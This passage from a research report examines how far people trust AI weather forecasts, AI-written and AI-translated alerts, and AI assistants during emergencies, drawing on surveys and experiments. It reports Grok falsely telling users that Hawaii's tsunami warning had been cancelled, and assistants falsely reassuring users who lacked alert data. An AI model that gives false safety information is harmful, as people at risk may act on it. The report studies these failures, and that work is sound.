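Edward Pope, who led the Met Office study, describes people's attitude as "rational scepticism". People have decades of experience with the existing forecasts and none with the new ones. But trust that is reasonable given what a person knows can still be lower than the source's abilities justify, which is under-trust as this report defines it. Whether people under-trust AI forecasts depends on how good those forecasts are.

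Pope has also studied how experience might change people's beliefs about accuracy. A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose someone who knows nothing about AI forecasts starts as if they had seen ten of them, five of which were right. After n more forecasts, k of them right, a sensible estimate of the accuracy is

(5 + k) / (10 + n)

If the AI is right on 51 of the next 60 days, the estimate rises from 50% to 80%. Storms are much rarer, so if five come in a year and the AI forecasts four of them correctly, the estimate for storms rises only to 60%.

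So experience should close the gap quickly for ordinary weather and slowly for dangerous weather, if people judge the AI's record on each separately. The survey's totals for daily and severe weather were nearly identical, which suggests that many people don't. After two months of good drizzle forecasts, they may also trust the AI's hurricane forecasts.

### How an AI weather model works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and computes how air, heat and moisture will move through it. The best such models take hours to run on weather agencies' supercomputers, according to *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (Martin and Lin, 2026). AI models learn from a reanalysis, which combines scattered measurements of past weather into a complete and physically consistent global record. The best-known reanalysis is ERA5. After training, an AI model takes the current state of the atmosphere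 and predicts the next one from the patterns it has learned.

The first well-known AI weather models came from NVIDIA, Huawei and Google DeepMind in 2022. Many of the teams that built them had no meteorologist. Martin and Lin, who interviewed 18 forecasters and meteorologists, report that these models' forecasts can break basic physical laws, which has made it harder for fields such as water management and insurance to adopt them. The early models also used the same global datasets as physics-based models, so the two kinds can share errors.

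AI forecasting models are now in routine use. ECMWF put its own model, AIFS, into daily operation in 2025, and FERS's *Data driven climate modelling* describes it running alongside the centre's older tools. The Royal Statistical Society's *CCTF publish new explainer* reports some evidence that AI can produce useful forecasts one to three months ahead.

Ben-Bouallègue (2026), of ECMWF, writes in *What is a realistic forecast?* that the AI approach has improved performance on standard measures such as the root mean squared error, but that people often question whether the forecasts are realistic. To see how a forecast can score well and be unrealistic, suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances, and leave the other dry.

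- A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and misses by 40 mm in both towns the other half. Its average squared error is (0 + 1,600) / 2 = 800.
- A forecast of 20 mm in both towns always misses by 20 mm in each. Its average squared error is 400.

The smooth forecast has half the squared error, but it describes weather that cannot happen. It would also never set off a flood warning with a threshold of 30 mm. A model trained to reduce squared error can therefore learn to blur the storms that people most need to know about.

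### AI models in dangerous weather

*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including AIFS, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The test cases, from 2020 to 2024, were heatwaves, freezes, outbreaks of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring floods). Where possible, the researchers checked forecasts against direct observations, such as thermometer readings and storm reports.

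A model that predicts disaster every day would score well on a test that used only disasters. The researchers therefore added days when heat, cold or thunderstorms came close to being extreme.

| Hazard | Where AI models did better | Where they did worse or no better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heatwaves | AIFS predicted the peak of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave better at every lead time; all the AI models did better on marginal days | None did better on the low temperature in that heatwave |
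| Freezes | No general lead; AIFS corrected its errors sooner than the other AI models | All struggled to predict the lowest temperatures far ahead |
| Severe thunderstorm outbreaks | Closer match to the affected area, with a lower false alarm ratio | Most gave no earlier signal; they overpredicted on marginal days |
| Atmospheric rivers | Closer match to the affected area almost everywhere; better landfall position in North America | Landfall position in Europe and Australia |
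| Tropical cyclones | Mostly better on air pressure at landfall in the Western Hemisphere | Wind speed at landfall in the Eastern Hemisphere |

The heatwave result shows why a single score isn't enough. McGovern and colleagues point out that hot nights add to deaths because people can't cool down. In the Pacific Northwest, where many homes lack air conditioning, AIFS would have forecast afternoon temperatures better, while the physics-based model would have been more accurate for the overnight low.

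On this evidence, it would have been right to trust the physics-based model more for a typhoon's winds in the Philippines, but probably not for an atmospheric river in California. The atmospheric river result needs some caution because the researchers compared the forecasts with ERA5, the kind of record AI models learn from, which may make those models look more accurate than they are. In one case, the physics-based model also predicted an intense stretch of an atmospheric river over British Columbia that AIFS missed.

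The models are too coarse to predict individual thunderstorms, so the researchers scored them on whether they put favourable conditions for severe storms in the right region. A forecast like that could help a forecaster plan staffing three days ahead, but the boat party can't use it to find out whether a squall will cross their lake. The differences in how many storm reports fell inside the predicted area were small.

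The benchmark doesn't yet cover flooding, blizzards or ice storms, so it can't show whether doubts about AI are justified for those hazards. It also compares single forecasts from models, while official warnings come from forecasters who can consult many models as well as radar. Three of the four AI models belong to families that date from 2022, so newer ones may do better. Despite these limits, the public's lower confidence in AI looks like under-trust for ordinary temperatures. People seem broadly right to trust AI less on a typhoon's winds, even if most of those who expressed lower confidence didn't have such a comparison in mind.

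American forecasters raise some of the same concerns. In slides from a talk at ECMWF, McGovern (2025) lists their fears that AI will miss rare extremes because its training data include so few, and that people will rely on it in conditions it wasn't trained on. Some also find it too opaque to use with confidence. But one forecaster was "all in favor" of any advantage AI could offer, since the agency's mission is to save lives and protect property.

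### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Well before AI weather models existed, psychologists were studying whether people discount a machine's advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had participants choose between a statistical model's predictions and a person's on tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. The model was more accurate, but participants who had watched it make predictions, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. They lost confidence in the model more readily than in a person who made larger mistakes.

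Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that lay people relied more on advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told the same advice came from other people, for instance when they guessed a person's weight from a photograph. This preference weakened when the choice was between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

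The two results are fairly compatible. People may expect a lot from an algorithm before they see it work, then judge it harshly when it errs, especially if they could rely on their own judgement instead. That makes weather forecasting a hard test for any algorithm, because its errors are bound to be frequent and public.

More recent work suggests that people's harsh judgement of AI may affect what they do less than what they say. Only one study in the 2026 review by Fike and colleagues tracked people after an AI made errors, and it found that their reliance on the AI fell less than their trust in it. In the 2026 pension experiment, people moved further towards the AI's advice than is typical in advice experiments, but the tasks differ too much for this comparison to prove that people favour AI advice.

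Neither label describes the British survey well. Numerical weather prediction is itself an algorithm run on some of the world's largest computers, so people who preferred it to AI weren't choosing a human over a machine. They also hadn't seen the AI make mistakes. They either preferred a method with a long record to one without, or disliked the word "AI". A survey could separate these explanations by describing the same new model to half the respondents as "AI" and to the rest as "a new computer model".

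For alerts, the missing comparison is between mistakes by an AI and mistakes by a person. *To run or not to run* sets out an experiment designed to make it. Its plan is for 420 people from a disaster-prone community to browse a simulated social media feed with a post about an approaching hurricane, which tells them to evacuate and names a shelter. The alert comes from either an AI or a human, and either contains a mistake or doesn't. Algorithm aversion predicts that the mistake will reduce compliance more when the AI made it:

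extra penalty for AI = (fall in compliance after an AI's mistake) − (fall after a human's mistake)

With about 105 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an extra penalty of a little over half a standard deviation. A smaller penalty could easily go undetected, though it might still matter in an evacuation of a million people.

### Alerts that AI writes

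AI can improve or worsen both the accuracy of an emergency alert and its wording. In *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, an article for the climate news site Grist, Bittle (2026) describes a case in which AI produced inaccurate information. After Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, an emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic to draw attention to the local risk. The graphic showed where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, an emergency management expert who heard about the graphic from a meteorologist, said it "was not meteorologically accurate".

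The manager held an official post, and the graphic presumably looked professional. A resident who relied on either cue would have trusted the graphic too much. A polished map used to be some evidence that a trained person had worked on it, but a chatbot can now make one for someone who has no way of checking it.

Most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, according to Bittle, but Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread. Its appeal is easy to understand, because people often write alerts that are full of jargon and leave things out. Snair, Miller and Erwin illustrate this in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* with a simulated alert about a derailed train leaking ammonia. It gives the location as "MP 28.3 BNSF corridor" and tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols immediately". Readers who don't know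 that "SIP" means "shelter in place" might trust the sender completely and still not know to go indoors.

AI could rewrite that message in plain language without changing any facts. If more people then went indoors, it would be because they understood the instruction, and their trust in the emergency service might not have changed. Researchers who recorded only compliance could mistake the effect of clearer wording for an increase in trust.

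Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, describes a study in Austin in which people often perceived weather emergency messages written by AI as more credible than those written by humans. In the study's first phase, researchers surveyed residents who speak Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese or Korean about emergency preparedness, trust in government and AI-generated messages. They then compared how people engaged with the human and AI messages.

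Junfeng Jiao, one of the researchers, thinks age is among the biggest influences on trust, since some people see technology as neutral and accurate. The article cites a report from Pearl.com, an AI platform with a commercial interest in the finding, in which about 40% of Gen Z and millennials said they trust AI more than humans in most cases. Texas Connect reports that the researchers also had trouble recruiting people from communities with less trust in institutions. If the most distrustful people didn't take part, the results may overstate how welcome AI messages would be across the city.

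Naming AI as the author seems to make a message less credible. The University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* describes an experiment in which people read a company's news release about a tainted product. Those who thought a human had written it rated it more credible and effective than those who thought AI had. It made no difference whether the release gave plain information, expressed sympathy or apologised. Readers didn't find the release more sympathetic when they thought a human had written it, so a belief that machines lack feeling doesn't seem to explain the lower ratings.

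Readers may have taken an AI byline on a company's message defending its product as a sign that the company hadn't made the effort to write to them itself. They might judge a weather service differently, since speed could be a good reason to use AI for a storm warning. Still, both findings could be true of the same alert. If AI's wording raised an alert's credibility by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale and the AI label lowered it by 0.3, the labelled alert would be slightly more credible than a typical human-written one, but less credible than the same text without the label. To measure the two effects separately, researchers would have to vary both who wrote the alert and who readers believed wrote it.

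The reader learns nothing about the storm in either case. Discounting a warning because of its AI label is under-trust if a meteorologist decided on the warning and AI only tidied the sentences. But if a chatbot also supplied the facts, as in Alabama, the reader has good reason to check them. A label that reads only "written with AI" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Alerts that AI translates

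Nearly 69 million people in the United States, about one in five, speak a language other than English at home. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the National Weather Service is using AI to translate its forecasts and warnings. The agency had depended on teams of bilingual forecasters who volunteered to translate on top of their normal work. It now works with LILT, a translation company, on Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and other languages.

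The partners began with a nine-month pilot at the forecast office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, using hurricane products.

1. The AI, which had learned from the office's translations of 2017 to 2020, drafted a Spanish version.
2. A forecaster edited the draft. After each change, the AI revised the rest of the sentence to fit.
3. Another person reviewed the text and approved each sentence.
4. The system stored approved sentences and reused them whenever the same English sentence came up again.

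Translating a tropical weather outlook used to take 10 to 30 minutes, but by 2023 it took two or three. The time to translate a public cyclone advisory fell from 45 minutes or more to between five and seven. Over the same period, the model's word prediction accuracy rose from an estimated 65% to 99%.

That score measures how closely the AI's output matches the editors' choices, not public trust or understanding. In a 300-word advisory, a score of 99% would leave about three words for an editor to change. Awkward adjectives would do little harm, but a wrong place name could send people the wrong way. The score could also rise if busy editors began to accept suggestions they would once have changed. In that case, the people whose job is to catch errors would be relying too much on the AI.

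Human translation was an imperfect standard, and even translations that matched the San Juan forecasters' wording exactly wouldn't have been clear to everyone. The forecasters called a thunderstorm a "tronada", but the program's bilingual staff found that Cubans and Mexicans, among others, didn't recognise the word. The national model now uses "tormenta eléctrica" or "tormenta". Linguists also removed more than 9,000 inconsistencies from about 44,000 previously translated sentences, many of them caused by small human errors or changing preferences.

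A reader who knows no English can't check a translated warning against the original. If the translation gives the wrong hour for a storm's arrival, that reader will probably blame the forecast, much as people in Los Angeles could have blamed officials for a software fault. The reader could also trust an incorrect English forecast because the Spanish translation is fluent.

Human review protects readers against translation errors, but it may be hardest to provide where readers most need it. One of the program's aims is fully automatic translation for offices with no bilingual staff, which are the least able to notice a bad sentence. Time also limits review, because a tornado warning may give people only minutes to take shelter, whereas forecasters in the pilot had an hour to check each hurricane product before the system sent it out.

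## Whether people trust AI assistants about risks

In the San Juan pilot, people checked every translation before the public saw it. When someone asks an AI assistant about tomorrow's storm, nobody checks the answer before that person reads it. The assistant may merge an official warning, an app's forecast and a news story into a few fluent sentences.

Suppose one of the friends asks an assistant on Friday evening whether they can take the boat out the next day. The assistant finds the storm warning and the app's forecast, and answers that Saturday will bring mostly light rain with a small chance of a storm. In the invented record used earlier, a storm came on about 14% of days with this combination of warning and forecast, so the answer is accurate. But it leaves out the warning, so the friends can't see that the two sources disagree. They also can't tell that "a small chance" is enough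 reason to cancel.

An assistant's answer could also be hours old, and it could depend on the question. "Is there a storm warning for the lake?" should bring up the warning, while "What should we wear on the lake tomorrow?" may not. A weather app shows everyone in a place the same forecast, so a user could count its hits and misses over time. A user can't track an assistant's record in the same way, because its accuracy depends on how the question is worded, whether it searched the web and which model produced the answer.

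### What people say about assistants

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults online in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region. Each person rated six sources of information on two of six topics, so each topic had roughly 650 respondents. The table shows how many trusted the accuracy of information from AI chatbots.

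| Topic | At least somewhat | Very much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On health, people trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers, television, and social media. The order was the same for climate change, except that chatbots ranked above friends and family.

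These figures are probably too high for the country as a whole, because people who join an online panel use chatbots more than most. About 68% of the sample used one at least weekly, compared with 35% in a survey by Ipsos for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Regular users were also far more likely to trust chatbots. On health, the published figures imply that about 76% of weekly users trusted them at least somewhat, and 47% of everyone else. With the BBC survey's share of weekly users, the total would be

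0.35 × 76% + 0.65 × 47% = 57%

The same rough correction lowers the figure for climate change from 70% to about 60%.

Trusting a source "at least somewhat" is a much lower bar than being confident enough to act on it, which may help explain why only about 40% of people in the Met Office survey were confident using AI weather forecasts for decisions. The two surveys are closer on the strongest answers, with 18% of people trusting chatbots very much on health and 11% very confident in AI forecasts. Most people in the chatbot survey were also rating something they used, whereas people in the weather survey had to imagine a future product.

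The subjects also differ. A chatbot can answer many questions about climate change from a large body of established science, so a person could sensibly trust it about climate change but not about whether a squall will cross a lake tomorrow. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that attitudes to AI depend heavily on its use. People tend to support AI where they think it adds to human abilities and to be more sceptical where they think it replaces human judgement. Neither British survey asked whether people would believe what a chatbot told them about a current warning.

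An experiment can separate distrust of AI from a low opinion of its answers, which surveys can't do. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans search results on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, but some people saw it labeled as AI-generated and others as an ordinary search result. The AI label lowered trust on average, which fits the British finding that people trust search more than chatbots. But this effect was less robust than the study's other results, and for vaccines and climate change it could easily be due to chance.

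People's ratings of AI assistants also predict their behaviour poorly. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a charity donation with an AI chatbot, discuss it with another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also as more sycophantic (inclined to flatter), but their donations were no different. Conversely, in a small cybersecurity experiment, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), four participants followed a chatbot's advice despite rating their trust in it as very low.

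### Answers during real emergencies

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami warnings around the ocean, including one for Hawaii at 2.43 pm. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, repeatedly gave users the false information that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3.23 pm. The center kept the warning in force until after 10.30 pm. Four minutes after one of these errors, Grok gave another user the correct information that evacuations were under way. People reported similar mistakes in the AI summaries above Google's search results.

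Grok attributed its error to the official source, so people who rightly trust official warnings had more reason to believe it. They could have looked for the official notice that the danger had passed, but the Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *ALL CLEAR* (2025) is dated 30 July. Social media was little help either, since AI-generated videos of giant waves drew millions of views that evening (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*).

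*AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) reports that advice from ChatGPT and other chatbots has also led to wilderness rescues. These cases show that some people rely on assistants when they are in danger, but rescue teams don't hear from hikers who got good advice, so the cases can't show how often assistants are wrong.

Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tried to measure false reassurance in an AI assistant's weather advice. Fadurudeen recorded US National Weather Service alerts over four days in October 2026. An assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave advice for 69 cases with an active alert and 32 without one. An answer counted as false reassurance if it described calm conditions or no immediate threat while an alert was active.

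| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Moderate or greater alarm on a quiet day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts and full instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts and minimal instructions | 0% | 88% | 3% |
| No alerts | 38% | 97% | 47% |
| No alerts, with an instruction to admit this | 45% | 100% | 47% |

Without access to the alerts, the assistant reassured many people who were at risk and alarmed nearly everyone who wasn't. Telling it to say that it couldn't see alerts didn't help. It did so in only 12 of 69 cases, and false reassurance rose from 38% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

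Access to the alerts removed false reassurance, but the instructions also mattered. Adding one sentence that instructed the model to state plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency cut alarms on quiet days from 88% to 31%. When the model had no set-up and received only a question about how to prepare in a given place, it asked what the user was preparing for and gave no guidance. All these versions ran on the same model, so users can predict little about how an assistant will perform in a storm from the name of its model.

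The 38% figure does not apply to assistants in general, many of which can search the web. Fadurudeen also built the system, scored the answers alone, and settled the final scoring rules after a first pass. The full system's rate was 9% in that first pass and zero under the final rules. The computer that recorded the alerts was in sleep mode for 77% of the period, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, and none of the alerts it recorded had the highest severity. The study also found a fault that could affect other products. Ten "tsunami warnings" in an early version of the data were official tests, which the assistant's software could have passed on to users as real.

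An assistant that can't find a forecast might try to make one. *AgentCaster* (2025) gave language models weather data and asked them to map the day's tornado risk. The official US outlook scored 18.31% on the study's accuracy scale, and the best model scored under 10%. Most models placed the centre of the threat more than 400 km off, compared with 182 km for the official outlook. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of that gap is out of date.

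Tests on medical emergencies suggest that assistants often lean towards caution. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes 1,680 trials in which a chatbot read about a patient and recommended how soon the person should get care. In cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians rated as emergencies, the chatbots underestimated the urgency 8.1% of the time. Of all their errors, 97% were recommendations that were too urgent. In the terms used for warnings, they had a high probability of detection and gave many false alarms. This caution may be sensible when a missed emergency can be fatal, but it makes the advice less useful for people with moderate problems, whose urgency the chatbots judged correctly only about 20% of the time.

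### When an ordinary person asks the question

In those trials, each chatbot received all the relevant facts in one message. People seldom describe their situation so completely. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine medical scenarios at home. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

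1. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 95% of cases.
2. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73%.
3. Participants who used the models named one in fewer than 35% of their final answers, a worse result than for people without the models.

Participants with AI help chose the right course of action no more often than those without it. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out important information. Participants also struggled to pick out the good suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were relevant, and participants' own lists were barely better, at 39%.

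Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice people got. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and newer ones may produce better follow-up questions. But even a better model can't account for details the user never mentions. Someone who asks for "tomorrow's weather" may not think to add that they'll be in an open boat. Official warnings and app notifications reach people who didn't know they had anything to ask about, whereas an assistant usually responds only when asked.

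### Explanations, length and confidence

An AI assistant's errors would matter less if people could tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports on 16 people who used ChatGPT to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics, and health or law. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing in nine. Agreement was therefore 28 percentage points higher when ChatGPT was right (97% versus 69%), though the sample was very small.

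A larger experiment in the same paper used an invented assistant called Theta, which was right on exactly half of the questions. When Theta explained its answers, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), other people did worse with Theta, answering correctly 67% of the time when it was right and 25% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they were also slightly more confident and spent less time on the question. If the questions had two possible answers, as in the earlier experiment, people followed wrong answers more often (75%) than right ones (67%). The researchers suggest that people's own intuitions were wrong on those questions. In that case, an assistant's errors are hardest to catch when they match what the user already thinks, as a mistaken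 forecast of good weather would for friends hoping for a fine Saturday.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to read an AI's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Participants generally overestimated it, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. The choice of questions may account for some of the overestimation, because the researchers included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. It is harder to explain the effect of length this way. That effect could make an assistant's five paragraphs more convincing than a two-line official warning.

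Steyvers and colleagues also changed the wording of explanations to match the probability the model gave its answer, so that an explanation began with an expression of doubt when the probability was low. People's estimates then became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can therefore use expressions of doubt that match the model's probabilities, as long as those probabilities tend to be lower for wrong answers.

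Li and Aral tested a cruder method, colouring the passages in which the AI had low or high confidence. People trusted the text less when they saw both colours, and less still when they saw only the colour for low confidence. This need not conflict with the other result, since they measured only how much people trusted the text, not whether that trust matched its accuracy. They also didn't test colouring only the high-confidence passages, so they can't show whether marking high confidence lowers trust by itself.

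*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which accurate confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. If an assistant gives each of ten answers a confidence score of 80%, a user with the right level of trust will expect about two to be wrong but won't know which ones.

### What citations add

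Findings on citations seem to conflict. In Li and Aral's experiment, links to references raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. In the experiment with Theta, links made people less likely to accept wrong answers. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a study of a chatbot for data analysis, citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate.

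The most likely explanation is that people in the second and third studies had a reason to check and an easy way to do it. The data chatbot's citations opened a window showing the steps behind each claim, and the people using Theta had to give an answer of their own. The 16 people who used ChatGPT gave 11 correct answers despite an error by ChatGPT, and seven of those came from people who had checked its sources. Li and Aral asked people only how much they trusted a text and whether they would share it, so links could affect their answers even if nobody opened them.

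An AI's explanation is a poor substitute for the source when people check AI-generated answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers using the full document, a few relevant passages from it, or an AI's explanation of whether it supported the answer. People with the passages were about as accurate as people with the full document, and faster. People with the AI's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long.

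A source can support an answer and still be a poor source. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, studied this problem for an Icelandic public service that uses AI to answer questions about the European Union. Before a referendum on membership talks, the system answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive and once by searching the open web. Five paid reviewers, all social-science students with a background in European affairs, then judged the answers and their sources.

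The reviewers examined 187 of the web-search answers and objected to at least one cited source in 65 of them (35%). Four-fifths of their objections were that a source was untrustworthy, and the rest were that it was irrelevant. The answers with bad sources were about as likely as the others to address the question, read well and avoid invented facts. The reviewers judged 47% of them fit to publish, compared with 81% of the others, but the reviewers had looked at the sources, and many readers never do.

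Each web answer cited about six sources, and answers with a bad source had between one and two. Someone who checked such an answer by opening one link at random would find nothing wrong about seven times in ten.

The archive's articles were trustworthy but dated from 2011 to 2013, and answers based on them addressed the question only 49% of the time, compared with 92% for web search. In most of the failures, the system replied that it lacked the information. This may annoy users, but it is far safer than Grok's false cancellation. Adding a list of trusted websites to the instructions for web search raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%.

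A referendum probably attracts more partisan writing than a storm does, so the 35% figure may not apply to weather. But during a storm, even a trustworthy page can be three hours out of date, and an assistant may still count copies of it as confirmation.

### Assistants, apps and official advice

None of these studies asked people to choose between an assistant's answer and an official warning that contradicted it. The closest is *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), an experiment in which community health workers in India received right and wrong advice from chatbots with different identities, including the health department and a fellow health worker. In ambiguous cases, the health department's bot did best on the study's measure of calibrated trust. Workers rejected its correct advice 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the fellow worker's bot, and they were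 also better at resisting its wrong advice.

The official identity did not make workers accept everything the bot said. The researchers think the bot's formal manner reminded workers of their training, which gave them something to compare its advice with. Most people have no such training in tsunamis, so an official name on a chatbot could raise their trust in right and wrong answers alike, as official attribution may have done for Grok's mistake.

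Some findings about weather apps probably apply to assistants as well. People rated their own weather app above apps in general, and regular use was similarly the strongest predictor of trust in chatbots in the British survey. An assistant that repeatedly gives false alarms could also lose people's trust. But it should be harder for people to learn from experience how much to trust an assistant about risks. Their experience with a weather app is all about weather, while they may come to trust an assistant through months of good recipes and work emails, which don't show how reliable it is about storms.

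The studies of conflicting forecasts apply least well to AI assistants. Seeing two snow forecasts disagree made students slightly more cautious, but if an assistant merges forecasts into one answer, users won't see any disagreement unless the assistant reports it.

Unlike a rain icon, an assistant could also ask the friends what they have planned, tell them about both the warning and the app's forecast, and explain that the risk is too high for an open boat. That would be better advice than either source gives alone, but none of these experiments tested whether assistants give it or whether people would cancel a trip because of it.

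## What brings reliance closer to reliability

An assistant that explained the warning, the app's forecast and the danger to an open boat would probably change some people's plans. A remedy works if it leads people to act more often when the risk justifies it and less often when it doesn't. Suppose a publicity campaign persuades people to act on more of a weather service's warnings. They now act on 70% of the warnings that justify action for them, up from 60%, but also on 40% of those that don't, up from 30%. They trust the warnings more, but they are no better at telling which ones justify action.

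Raising trust may not change behaviour. In *Communicating weather warnings to the Swiss population*, Popovic, Asseburg and Weber (2023) showed 2,000 people short warnings of storms or heavy rain and recorded their spontaneous associations with each one. People were more inclined to act on a warning if they associated it with danger or felt that it affected them, but associating it with trust made almost no difference. The study measured only intentions to act, and if most respondents already trusted official warnings, there was little room for more trust to have an effect.

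### Stating the chance of harm

The best-supported remedy is to tell people how likely the harm is. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, tested this with a version of the road-salting task. Salting cost $1,000 a night and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing exceeded about 17%.

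LeClerc gives a longer account of the first experiment, in which 284 students each made 120 decisions. Everyone saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as days in 100. Others saw advice from a computerised aid that recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. On half the nights the temperature forecast was off by 3.3°F on average, and on the other half by 6.5°F.

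The table covers students who began with the more accurate forecasts. "Extra expense" is how much more their decisions cost per night, on average, than the best possible decisions.

| Students saw the temperature and... | Extra expense, accurate forecasts | Extra expense, less accurate forecasts | Salted at a 10–16% risk (not worthwhile) | Salted at a 17–23% risk (worthwhile) | Trust (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
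| nothing else | $140 | $521 | 30% | 49% | 2.14 |
| advice | $127 | $459 | 22% | 49% | 2.21 |
| a percentage | $91 | $355 | 10% | 35% | 2.58 |
| days in 100 | $89 | $320 | 21% | 46% | 2.82 |

Students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions. Overall, they salted on 77% of the nights when it was worthwhile and 16% of the nights when it wasn't, compared with 70% and 26% for the other students. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well they told the nights apart, was 61 percentage points instead of 44. Their trust was also higher, but the wider gap is the better reason to recommend probabilities.

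Advice alone made no significant difference, although a student who always followed it would have had no extra expense. The students relied too little on advice that was as good as a forecast allows.

When a forecast of 34°F becomes less accurate, a freeze becomes more likely, so a sensible manager salts more. On nights when salting was worthwhile under both the more and less accurate forecasts, students who saw the chance of freezing salted more often when the forecasts were less accurate (72%, up from 64%), while students who didn't see it salted less often (58%, down from 63%). This second group may have noticed that the forecasts had got worse and ignored them instead of being more careful.

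Percentages didn't help at risks just above the threshold, which matters for warnings. At a 17–23% risk, students who saw a percentage salted only 35% of the time, less often than students who saw only a temperature. Few students named a cut-off when asked about their strategy, but those who gave one as a percentage put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. Of the 155 students who saw the chance of freezing in either form, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. A low percentage can therefore reassure people who ought to act. If the friends hear that the chance of a storm is 14%, that will help them only if they also know that 5% is enough to cancel.

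The benefit was also limited to the 150 students who began with the more accurate forecasts. Among the 134 who began with the less accurate ones, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust. If a new app's forecasts are inaccurate in its first month, adding percentages probably won't make up for it.

Advice and probabilities may work best together, because advice includes a threshold for acting, which people seldom work out for themselves. In the cry-wolf experiment, students who already had advice made better decisions when they also saw the probability. A weather service can't give advice that suits everyone, because people have different thresholds. But it could advise particular groups, for example by telling people in small boats to stay ashore whenever the forecast probability is above 5%.

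### When people misread a percentage

Forecasters get these probabilities from ensembles. They run a computer forecast perhaps 20 to 50 times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce each outcome. If it rains in 15 of 50 runs, the raw chance of rain is 30%, which they can correct using the system's past errors. In *Probability forecasts*, Mylne (2026) writes that ensembles have more predictive skill than single forecasts but are harder to interpret and communicate.

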